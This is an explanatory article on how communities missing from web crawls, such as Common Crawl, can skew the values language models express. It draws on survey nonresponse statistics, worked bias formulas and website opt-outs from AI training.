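# How missing communities in web data skew the values language models learn

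## How web text shapes the values a model expresses

A large language model produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. It learns to do this from a body of text called its training corpus, and for most models a large part of that corpus comes from the public web. Web text contains facts, but also advice, sermons, complaints and arguments about how people ought to live. A model can therefore answer questions that have no factual answer, such as whether grown children owe their parents a home, and its answers tend to be closer to some people's views than to others'.

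Some communities supply much more web text than others. A group is absent if its share of the training corpus falls far below its share of the population of interest. Some absent groups have no internet connection, some speak a language with few websites, and others block the programs that gather text for AI developers. Their absence plausibly changes the positions a model takes, but this is harder to show because few studies have followed one group from its missing text to the answers of a finished model.

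### From a web page to an answer

A member of a fishing cooperative might post a page on its small website arguing that a boat should pass to the child who works on it rather than to the eldest. This moral position can influence a model only if the page gets through several stages, any of which could exclude it.

The earliest step is publication, which requires someone to write the argument down on a page anyone can open. If the members settle such matters on the quay or in a private messaging group, a crawler (a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches) has no page to copy.

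The crawler also has to find the page's address, usually through a link, and the page has to rank high enough for the crawler to visit it. Developers build many training corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, reports that the archive's database held 25 billion known addresses in August 2023, while a monthly crawl stopped at about three billion, so any given crawl leaves out most known pages. The cooperative may also bar crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website they may fetch. Common Crawl respects these files, though a crawler can ignore them.

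Even when the crawler visits a site, it can miss some of the content. Common Crawl collects almost only HTML, the code of ordinary web pages, and rarely keeps PDFs or images. If the cooperative had posted its argument in a scanned newsletter, the argument would be lost even though the crawler had reached the site. Baack adds that because the crawler runs from the United States, multilingual sites tend to send it their English version.

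Developers then filter the pages the crawler fetched. They sort pages by language, delete those with words from a blocklist, discard text that an automatic classifier scores as poor, and remove duplicates. The cooperative's page could fail any of these tests. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

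Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses the text that is left. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats this over the whole corpus. If 95 of every 100 passages about inheritance favor equal shares, a model that predicts well will usually complete a neutral sentence about inheritance in favor of equal shares. The cooperative's page shifts those probabilities very slightly, and a thousand pages like it would shift them further.

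After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers use post-training to shape how it responds. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and the language model learns to write answers that receive high rewards. A small number of people can have a large effect on the model during this stage. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers". Even if a community's pages survived every earlier stage, its values can still be lost in post-training because none of its members rates answers or writes the instructions for raters.

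When a user asks a model who should inherit a boat, both the corpus and the raters have influenced the answer. The user cannot tell from the answer alone at which stage the cooperative's view was lost.

### What Common Crawl collects

Gil Elbaz, who had worked at Google, founded Common Crawl as a nonprofit in 2007. He wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of crawl data that only large search engines possessed, and AI developers became its main users much later. More than 80 percent of the tokens in GPT-3's training data came from it, according to Baack. A Mozilla Foundation report of 2024, which Common Crawl cites, found that 64 percent of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of the archive. Each month brings a new crawl. Common Crawl put the one for November 2026 at 2.2 billion pages, and the slightly smaller August crawl drew on 33.1 million registered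 domains, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, report. (A registered domain is a name such as example.org together with everything under it.)

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their pretraining data. Findings about Common Crawl may apply only partly to these companies' models.

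Sebastian Nagel, a Common Crawl engineer, gave a compact account of the selection rule when Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked about it on the project's mailing list. The crawl is a stratified sample: it treats each registered domain as a separate layer and takes more pages from domains with a higher rank. The rank comes from harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines as

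C(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), added up over every domain y except x itself,

where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from domain y to domain x. In Common Crawl's use, links pointing toward a domain are the ones that count. Another domain that links to it directly adds 1 to its score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain three links away adds 1/3.

This scoring favors websites that popular sites link to. If a million domains link to an online encyclopedia, a website whose only incoming link is from that encyclopedia scores 1 for the encyclopedia and half a million for those domains. If fifty cooperatives all link to one another and receive no other links, each scores only 49. A community can therefore be active and closely connected internally and still rank near the bottom.

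Common Crawl has a good reason to use harmonic centrality, which is harder for spammers to manipulate than Google's better-known PageRank. But Baack concludes that using it makes content from digitally marginalized communities less likely to enter the archive. This follows from how the measure works, but his study is based on interviews and documents and does not measure the size of the effect.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, who work for Common Crawl, modeled 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a pool of domains. The model fitted the overlaps between crawls best when about 40 percent of the pool formed a permanent core that every crawl captures, while the remaining domains come and go. If each crawl reaches roughly 78 percent of those remaining domains, as their coverage estimate suggests, the core makes up about 46 percent of the domains in a single crawl. The pool contains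 only domains that the crawler's rules make eligible, so the coverage estimate doesn't account for websites that never qualify.

Common Crawl's statements differ on how representative its archive is. Its statistics page describes an effort to make every monthly snapshot "a representative and diverse sample", and Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, names the representation of "Language, Community, and Culture" as one of the organization's values. But Skrenta, its executive director, also called the crawl "by no means comprehensive" when Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked what share of the open web it covers. He wanted better coverage of under-represented languages but feared that crawling more aggressively would fill the archive with junk. The main crawl engineer told Baack that the data were "reasonably representative" but that the common description of them as the entire web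 was "absolutely not true". In Baack's reading, Common Crawl does not claim to offer a representative sample.

Nobody has a list of all web pages against which to check whether a sample is representative. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh, replying in the same 2025 discussion, put the share of the web covered at zero "to quite a few decimal places", because websites now generate pages on request and the web has no fixed size. Even a perfect sample of pages would be a poor basis for learning what a population thinks, because it would count a prolific publisher thousands of times and omit anyone who never posts.

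### What counts as a value

A model's values, in the sense that matters for absent groups, are the positions it takes on questions of judgment. This definition describes the model's answers and leaves open whether it cares about anything. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, similarly defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question.

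Such definitions are uncommon in research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Smart and colleagues started from four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. By their count, 79 percent of the 94 neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91 percent do not say which group's values a model should follow. Eighty-two percent use preferences as a stand-in for values, typically by recording which of two answers a rater chose.

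The exact percentages are uncertain, but "most papers" is a safe reading. Pairs of reviewers agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but much of that agreement could be chance. Their average kappa was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means pure chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The starting papers also center on learning from human preferences, so one would expect the papers descended from them to do the same. The 91 percent figure matters most for absent groups, because a developer who never says whose values a model should reflect has no way of noticing who is missing. Only 29 of the 94 papers state how many people rated answers, and the number was usually below 100.

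### Putting survey questions to a model

Researchers usually borrow questions from opinion surveys to find out whose views a model's answers resemble. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust. Its seventh wave reached 93,728 respondents in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses several of its items, including how important family is in one's life and whether men make better political leaders than women, both on a four-point scale. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built in 2023 from Pew Research Center polls, serves the same purpose for groups within the United States. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) argues that surveys are attractive because other sources don't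 combine many countries, identical questions and demographic details about each respondent.

Researchers can compare a model's values with people's by asking it a survey question and computing how far its answer lies from the distribution of people's answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, did this with 101 World Values Survey questions and four models, scoring each gap from 0 (identical) to 1 (as far apart as possible). For questions with ordered options, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other.

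Suppose 10 percent of people strongly agree with a statement, 20 percent agree, 30 percent disagree and 40 percent strongly disagree, and the model answers "disagree". After the first three options, the cumulative shares are 10, 30 and 60 percent for the people and 0, 0 and 100 percent for the model. The differences add up to 80 points, and dividing by the three steps on the scale gives about 27 points, or a gap of 0.27. No other single answer would give a smaller gap. The average gaps that Wedgwood and colleagues found for plain English questions, between about 0.31 and 0.37, therefore come partly from comparing one answer with a divided public.

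The wording of a request also affects how closely a model's answers match a group's views. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 the questions in a country's language without naming the country, the gap between its answers and those of the people surveyed in that language grew very slightly, by 0.005. When they asked it to predict how a person from the country would answer, the gap shrank by 0.073. A model can evidently predict a group's views to some extent without expressing them by default, so a study of absent groups has to be clear about whether it is testing the model's predictions or its default answers. Refusals can also leave missing data in the measurement, as Gemini 2.5 Flash gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction questions.

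Technical settings can change the result even more. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the average answers of four small models with national averages. On a squared-difference scale, a Mistral model that reasoned before answering differed from the United States average by 0.022 when it chose words with some randomness, and by 0.188 when it always picked the most probable word. On the same scale, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. This one setting therefore determines whether the model looks roughly like a Western country or unlike any country in the comparison.

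Libovický also checked whether models' answers correlate with one another as people's do. For example, people who support a larger public role for religion may also think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He measured how far these patterns of correlation differ, and human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The Mistral setup with the best average score was 1.62 away from the American pattern, so it matched the averages without reproducing how people's views combine.

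Researchers can also study a model's values without questionnaires. Huang and colleagues used Claude models to label the values in 308,210 conversations from one week of February 2025 and found "helpfulness" in 23.4 percent of them and "professionalism" in 22.9 percent. These conversations are closer to what users encounter than a forced choice about political leaders. But no cross-section of the public has answered the same requests, so researchers cannot use the labels to tell whose views are missing. Surveys remain the practical way to make that comparison, and their results are most trustworthy when the same prompt, settings and scoring apply to every group.

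### Three reasons for absence

Refusal means that text exists but its owners keep it from AI developers. Sites can also block crawlers for other reasons. Baack notes that the New York Times blocks Common Crawl to keep its content out of AI training, whereas Facebook blocked it long before AI training became controversial. People who refuse may also hold different views from otherwise similar people who don't, which would make their absence harder to correct statistically.

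People without an internet connection, a device or the time to write publish little online. There is usually no withheld text to recover, so a developer who wants to know their views has to ask them.

A lack of text in a language can affect even people who are online every day. They may speak one language at home and write in another, or write in a language whose few websites attract hardly any links. Common Crawl has asked native speakers to review links to sites in such languages before it adds them to its crawl. This may find pages the crawler missed, but it cannot help if nobody has written pages in the language.

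A single community can be absent for all of these reasons at once. A small language may have elders who are offline, younger speakers who post in the national language, and an association that keeps its recordings off the web. A count of pages in that language would be low, but it wouldn't distinguish between these reasons.

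## The statistics of missing voices

The reason a group is missing from the data determines whether the people who do appear can stand in for those who don't. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Some of the people they contact never answer, so they must use the answers they receive to draw conclusions about everyone else. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who don't answer differ from those who do.

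*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a paper on using language models in social research, likens the weak coverage of rural people and minority-language communities in training data to an old problem with sampling frames, the lists from which surveys draw the people they contact. Survey statistics has exact formulas for how far missing people shift an average, but a corpus differs from a survey in ways that limit their use for training data.

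### What the absence depends on

Before 1976, statisticians usually assumed that data went missing purely by chance, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). In a paper that year, Donald Rubin recommended modeling the process that makes data missing. The classification that grew out of his paper uses the response propensity, which is the probability that a person's views enter the data. It sorts missing data by what that probability depends on.

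Data are missing completely at random if everyone has the same response propensity. Stef van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A disk failure that wiped one in ten of a web crawl's files, regardless of their content, would have a similar effect. The corpus would shrink, but its mix of views would stay the same apart from chance variation.

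Data are missing at random if a person's chance of responding depends only on traits that researchers can observe. Suppose speakers of a small language publish far fewer pages per person than speakers of a large one, but within each language people who favor equal inheritance are exactly as likely to publish as people who oppose it. The corpus as a whole then misrepresents the population, but the few pages in the small language are a fair sample of its speakers' views. Despite the term, the absence follows a pattern, and chance determines only who goes missing among people with the same observed traits.

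Data are missing not at random if the chance that a person's view is recorded depends on the view itself, even among people with the same observed traits. Authors who distrust AI companies are presumably more likely to block crawlers than otherwise similar authors who trust them. A researcher who used the resulting corpus to estimate public trust in AI companies would miss the most distrustful people because of their distrust. Comparing the remaining authors with one another would not reveal how many were missing.

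Let R be 1 if a person's view is in the data and 0 if it isn't, let Y be the view, and let X be that person's observed traits.

- Missing completely at random: Pr(R = 1 | X, Y) = Pr(R = 1)
- Missing at random: Pr(R = 1 | X, Y) = Pr(R = 1 | X)
- Missing not at random: Pr(R = 1 | X, Y) still varies with Y when X is fixed

These are simplified versions. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, reviewed the literature and found two different conditions called "missing at random". Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Given the observed values, the probability of that pattern must be the same whatever the missing values are. Most later authors require this of every pattern that could have occurred, and several cite Rubin for this stricter condition. Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't mention "missing completely at random".

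Rubin's condition is attractive because it is the weakest simple one under which researchers can ignore why data are missing and still draw correct conclusions. But *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* also points out that nobody can test it, because the values that would reveal a violation are the missing ones. Sverchkov, in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse*, notes that most survey adjustment methods still assume that data are missing at random, and that this assumption fails in many practical situations.

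American surveys of volunteering have failed in a way that is close to what happens on the web. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes research by Abraham and colleagues on why these surveys disagree about how many people volunteer. Volunteers answered surveys at higher rates than other people, so a survey with a low response rate tends to include too many of them. The difference persisted within demographic groups, so adjusting for traits such as age or sex could not remove it.

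People write much of the web's text without pay, including encyclopedia entries, product reviews and forum answers. If these writers are more public-spirited or more opinionated than neighbors of the same age and education, web text overrepresents their views. This is an inference from surveys, and testing it directly would require the views of people who never post.

### How absence shifts an average

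The simplest formula comes from imagining that each person either always answers or never does. Under that assumption, as Groves and Couper show in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, the bias in an average is

bias = missing share × (mean of those present − mean of those absent).

In one example, the people who answer a survey spend an average of $201 on clothing in a quarter. If 40 percent of the population is missing and spends an average of $228, the survey's average is $10.80 too low. If only 5 percent is missing but spends an average of $501, the survey's average is $15 too low. The second error is larger, even though fewer people are missing, because their spending differs much more from that of the people who answered. If 40 percent is missing and spends an average of $501, the error grows to $120.

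A low share of web text is therefore weak evidence of bias on any particular question. If a community agrees with everyone else about honesty, its absence will not shift the average view of honesty, but it could shift the average view of inheritance. Survey research supports this caution. A compilation of 59 studies cited by the National Research Council found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. In another study, researchers compared a survey with a 25 percent response rate to a more rigorous one that reached 50 percent, and the results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons.

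In practice people rarely fall into fixed camps of publishers and non-publishers. Someone may post about a custom one year and keep quiet the next. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, therefore gives each person a response propensity between 0 and 1, and the formula becomes

bias ≈ covariance of response propensity and view ÷ mean response propensity.

The covariance is positive if people who hold the view are more likely to enter the data and negative if they are less likely to. Both the covariance and the bias are zero if everyone has the same propensity to enter or if propensity is unrelated to the view. Because the bias is the covariance divided by the mean propensity, a given covariance produces a larger bias when few people take part.

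Bethlehem applies the formula to ordinary surveys and to web questionnaires that anyone can fill in. Surveys by Statistics Netherlands had response rates of about 60 percent. A Dutch web questionnaire in 2006 drew some 170,000 people, far more than most surveys reach, but only 1.3 percent of the country's adults. The questionnaire's worst possible bias was more than ten times that of the surveys. A web corpus is closer to this questionnaire than to an official survey, because nobody selects the contributors, people outside the population of interest can take part, and one person can contribute many times.

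### Why a larger corpus may be no better

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) proved an identity that shows when even a corpus of billions of pages won't average out such problems.

Let f be the fraction of the population in the data, which is also the mean of R. The gap between the average view in the data and the average view in the population equals the covariance of R and Y divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives

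error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and holding the view. The middle term shrinks as the data cover more of the population. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of people's views, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The identity is exact and holds however the data were collected, provided the recorded views are accurate.

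The identity also makes it possible to state how much a biased dataset is worth. A simple random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m, if the population is large. The squared error of the biased dataset is ρ² × σ² × (1 − f)/f. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

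This formula uses the fraction of the population in the data, not the number of people. With a data defect correlation of 0.05, which most researchers would consider tiny, a dataset covering half of all eligible American voters, or about 115 million people, is only as informative as a random sample of 400.

Meng's main application is the 2016 presidential election. He guessed that all the polls before the election combined had reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He estimated ρ by comparing each state's results in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, with the actual vote. The correlations for Donald Trump's support clustered around −0.005. Putting both numbers into the formula gives an effective sample size of about 400, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A random sample of 2.3 million would have had a margin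 of about 0.06 points.

The 2.3 million is a rough total from pooling polls that nobody actually combined into one dataset, but the correlation comes from real responses. It corresponds to a small difference in response rates. If the electorate is evenly split, and 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answer polls while 1.05 percent of other voters do, the pooled polls put his support at 47.5 percent.

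Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) examined large, unrepresentative surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. In the spring of 2021, a survey of Facebook users run with Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group collected about 250,000 responses a week from American adults. By the end of May, its estimate of the share who had received at least one vaccine dose was 70 percent, while the official count was 53 percent, according to Harvard's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’*. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round overestimated the share by 14 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10.

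A panel that the polling company Ipsos ran for the news site Axios had only about 1,000 respondents per round, yet its 95 percent confidence interval contained the official vaccination rate in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos recruited the panel by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither at home. Only 21 respondents in one March round came from this offline group, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point. A small sample did not guarantee accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official rate.

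Adjusting for known traits did not make the larger surveys accurate either. The Facebook survey's adjustment left out education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence explain part of the remaining error, because they are related to vaccination and neither survey adjusted for them.

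These researchers could calculate ρ, the data defect correlation, only because health authorities had counted the doses. No one can calculate it from a dataset alone, because R equals 1 for everyone in the dataset. No authority counts how many people think a boat should go to the child who works on it. The closest substitute is a careful survey such as the World Values Survey, but some of the people it samples don't respond.

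More data does help when it covers most of a population. Meng compares a survey that contacts about 1 percent of a population and gets answers from 60 percent of those it contacts with an administrative dataset that covers 80 percent of the population. The administrative data give a more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is about 26 times as large as the survey's. Web text seems unlikely to reach that coverage on most moral questions, because four out of five people would need to have written down a view where a crawler could find it.

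### Two groups and one norm

This example applies the formulas to an invented population. Group A makes up 80 percent of it, and 40 percent of A endorses a norm, for example that grown children owe their parents a home. Group B makes up the other 20 percent, and 90 percent of B endorses the norm. True support is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 50 percent.

Now suppose each author writes one page that states a view, and B's members are a quarter as likely as A's to have a page in the crawl. This could happen if they were half as likely to write one and the crawler was half as likely to find it, because the probabilities at successive stages multiply. The crawl would then contain 50 pages from B for every 800 from A. Of those 850 pages, 320 from A and 45 from B endorse the norm, which is 43 percent, so an evenly divided population appears to have a clear majority against it.

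Bethlehem's formula gives the same answer. If 4 percent of A and 1 percent of B publish, the mean response propensity is 0.034 and the covariance between propensity and endorsement is −0.0024. Dividing the covariance by the mean gives −0.071, a downward bias of about seven percentage points.

Collecting more text of the same kind does not change the estimate. If 40 percent of A and 10 percent of B published, the covariance and the mean would both be ten times as large, so their ratio would stay the same. In Meng's identity, the middle term falls from 5.3 to 1.4, but ρ goes from −0.026 to −0.101 and cancels the reduction. Even if every member of A and a quarter of B published, the estimate would still be 43 percent. The effective sample size is about 50 people in all these cases.

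If B published nothing, the estimate from the text would be 40 percent, a shift only three points larger than when B publishes at a quarter of A's rate. But a complete absence leaves no text from which to learn B's view. Statisticians use the term positivity for the condition that every group has some chance of appearing in the data.

So far, publishing has depended only on an author's group, so views are missing at random once each author's group is known. Suppose instead that the few members of B who reject the norm publish as readily as members of A, while those who endorse it publish at a sixth of that rate. B's overall rate is still a quarter of A's, but only 60 percent of B's pages endorse the norm, as do 41 percent of all pages. Counting each of B's pages four times would recover the true figure of 50 percent in the original version, but would give only 44 percent in this one. Someone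 who saw only the pages, and not the population, could not tell which version was true.

### Where a corpus differs from a survey

Survey designers first define the population they want to study, such as all adults in Massachusetts, and then look for a list that matches it as well as possible, as *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (2024) explains. The list lets them see who failed to answer. A corpus is assembled from pages, without a list of the people who might have written one, so its builders can't see who is missing in the same way.

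*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which deals with companies that use language models to simulate customers, sets three strict conditions for correcting nonresponse. The company must have a complete record of everyone it invited, including traits of those who did not respond; the data must be missing at random; and everyone must have had some chance of responding. If any condition fails, the paper advises collecting better human data or abandoning the estimate. A web corpus cannot meet the first condition, because nobody was invited. A census can supply the size of many groups, but web pages seldom state which group their author belongs to.

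Without a list, it is also impossible to separate two errors that survey statisticians treat differently, because both leave the same gap in a corpus. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) distinguishes undercoverage, in which people are missing from the list, from nonresponse, in which people on the list don't answer. It proposes a similar accounting of errors for machine-learning training sets but acknowledges that the adaptation raises several challenges.

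Web pages also differ from survey responses as units of data. In a survey, each respondent gives one answer to a known question, whereas a web page may state several views or none. A news report quotes people on both sides, and a novelist may have a villain voice a norm without endorsing it. Meng's identity requires accurate records of people's views, so researchers must decide what view each page expresses before they can apply the identity, and mistakes in those decisions add an error that it does not cover.

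Prolific authors can make the error larger. If one of a hundred authors writes 900 pages and the others write one each, about 90 percent of the text comes from a single person. This skews the average unless prolific authors think like everyone else, which there is little reason to expect. Meng's weighted version of the identity covers this case if each author is weighted by the number of pages they wrote. The middle term then becomes √((1 − f + CV²)/f), where CV is the standard deviation of pages per author divided by the mean. In the two-group example with 3.4 percent of people publishing, a CV of 5 would raise this term from 5.3 to about 28, so the same correlation between writing and opinion would produce about five times the error.

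Other people still write about a community that publishes nothing, whereas a person who declines a survey leaves only a blank. Missionaries, journalists, tourists and government officials may have described group B's family customs. Their pages could reduce the bias if they describe B's views accurately, or increase it if they don't. The two-group calculation leaves these pages out, so its 43 percent reflects only what the groups themselves wrote.

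A survey is designed to estimate something about a population, whereas the defining goal of a language model, according to *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024), is to approximate a probability distribution over texts. A model that gives the norm a 43 percent chance after a neutral prompt is therefore accurate by the standard of pretraining. The seven-point error appears only when the model is compared with the population, and pretraining includes no such comparison. Better pretraining on the same corpus would bring the model closer to 43 percent.

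But a model learns more than a single average. From the same 850 pages it could learn that A's members mostly reject the norm and B's mostly endorse it. If a prompt made clear that the writer came from B, an accurate model would put the chance of endorsement at 90 percent, provided B's few pages were typical of B. This may be part of why GPT-5.4, in the work by Wedgwood and colleagues, came closer to a country's survey answers when they asked it to predict them. The bias formulas apply most directly to what a model says when it has no information about the person it is talking to. Likewise, an effective sample size of 50 applies to one average on one question, and the corpus could still be an excellent source on grammar or on which opinions exist.

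Matching the average answers would not be enough either, as Libovický's comparison of correlation patterns showed. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested language models as substitutes for survey participants and measured how well the simulated respondents covered the range of real ones. On both surveys it used, other humans covered the real respondents better than any model did. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer independently of the others. A model's simulated answers could thus show the right level of support for a norm in group B while representing hardly any of its members.

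### Choosing the population

Every formula above subtracts a true value from an estimated one, and the true value depends on whose views count. In Meng's election example, the effective sample size is 400 when the population is everyone eligible to vote. If the population is only the people who voted, the same polls cover a larger fraction of it, and the same gap in response rates gives an effective sample size of 1,156.

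The choice can matter far more for a language model. In the two-group example, the text suggests 43 percent support, which is seven points too low for the population as a whole. If the developer cares about the model's users instead, and B makes up only 5 percent of them, true support is 42.5 percent and the same text is almost exactly right. If the population of interest is the speakers of B's language, and they all belong to B, true support is 90 percent and the same text is 47 points too low.

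A developer might average over all humans because a widely used model affects even people who never use it. Small communities then have little effect on the average. If B were 1 percent of humanity and absent from the corpus, the average would be off by half a point, and a developer could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. B's members might still notice a problem when they asked the model for advice about their parents.

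Choosing current users makes sense because they receive the answers. But it is also partly circular, because people may stay away from a model that serves them badly, and their absence then makes the model look well matched to its public. Speakers of a language are a natural choice for questions asked in that language, and choosing them keeps small communities visible. But this choice ignores differences among people who share a language, and it works poorly for English, which people all over the world use for school, work and the internet.

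None of these populations is right for every purpose. A developer could justify using speakers of the language as the target population for personal advice and all humans for a question about global policy, but would need to measure underrepresentation separately for each. Matching a population's average view is also a moral choice, since a majority can be unjust to a minority. But a developer still has to specify a population, because the size of the bias is undefined without a true value to subtract from the estimate.

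## Websites that opt out of AI training

An opt-out is a signal that a site or author does not want AI developers to train on its content. Opt-outs are easier to study than most other gaps in web data because a site has to post its refusal where crawlers can read it. Researchers can count the refusals and usually open the pages they cover. But the signal rarely includes a reason, and the people who wrote the pages often had no part in the decision.

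### How a site refuses

Most opt-outs are lines in a robots.txt file, a format that dates from 1994. Each group of rules in the file names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. A site owner who wants to keep all the site's pages from OpenAI names the company's crawler, GPTBot, and disallows "/", which stands for the whole site. To keep the pages out of Common Crawl, the owner does the same for CCBot.

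Some of the names, such as Google-Extended, don't belong to a separate crawler. Google offers this one for sites that want to stay in its search results but out of its AI models. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), the name covers both training Google's Gemini models and grounding, in which a model draws on web pages while it composes an answer.

Listing crawlers one by one is tedious, and the list keeps growing. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) lists 63 crawler names that AI services use. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, introduced an alternative called Content Signals. A site adds a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt to permit or refuse particular uses of its content, regardless of who fetches it.

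Network-level blocking goes further, because the site's server, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, refuses to send pages to a visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. The news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested blocked visitors based only on the name they gave, so a crawler that gave a different name would have got through.

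European law gives these signals some force. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use, for example by machine-readable means. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that courts disagree about whether an opt-out in ordinary language is enough. In the five countries Lawenda studied, however, fewer than one site in a thousand had an opt-out in its terms of service.

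### What an opt-out cannot do

A crawler can ignore robots.txt. Research cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the major AI crawlers generally respect the file. Another study found only moderate compliance among AI bots, partly because some visitors use a false name.

A refusal also applies only to the crawlers it names. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that block AI crawlers by name, the share that also block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, ranges from 18 percent in Hungary to 53 percent in Poland. The owners of the other sites may believe they have refused AI training, but Common Crawl can still copy their pages, and any developer can then download the copies.

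A site's text can also remain in training data after the site opts out. Common Crawl checks robots.txt when it visits a page, but it keeps what it collected before the site opted out. Text also spreads to other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large corpus, removed every site that had opted out, and searched the rest for passages of 50 consecutive tokens that also appear on the New York Times website. Before the removal, 0.354 percent of documents contained such a passage. Afterward, 0.267 percent still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

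Whoever runs a website decides whether it opts out of AI training. A woman who posts about her marriage on a forum can't edit the forum's robots.txt, so she can't withhold her posts if the forum allows AI crawlers, or contribute them if it doesn't.

### The shared token of October 2026

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honor a single instruction that websites can use to refuse AI training by all participating companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the specification and told a mailing list on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had begun building support for it.

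To opt out of AI training, a site writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts the token `__usage_ai-training` where the name of a crawler would go. In the draft's example, a site refuses training on everything except its press kit by disallowing every path and then allowing the press-kit folder. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, says the main advantage is that many existing crawlers could read such a group almost immediately. A competing proposal would add a new kind of line, but Google's software currently discards lines it doesn't recognize.

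According to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026), earlier refusals don't count as the shared preference, even if a site's rule bars all crawlers from the whole site. To express that preference, each site has to add the new group or have a vendor add it.

*Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft will honor the new preferences from February 1, 2027. Sites that have been refusing through its older NoArchive and NoCache tags must switch by March 1 or lose their restrictions, so some may re-enter Microsoft's training data because their operators missed the announcement. Google plans to start in early 2027. OpenAI expects to do so "in the coming months", and Anthropic has given no start date.

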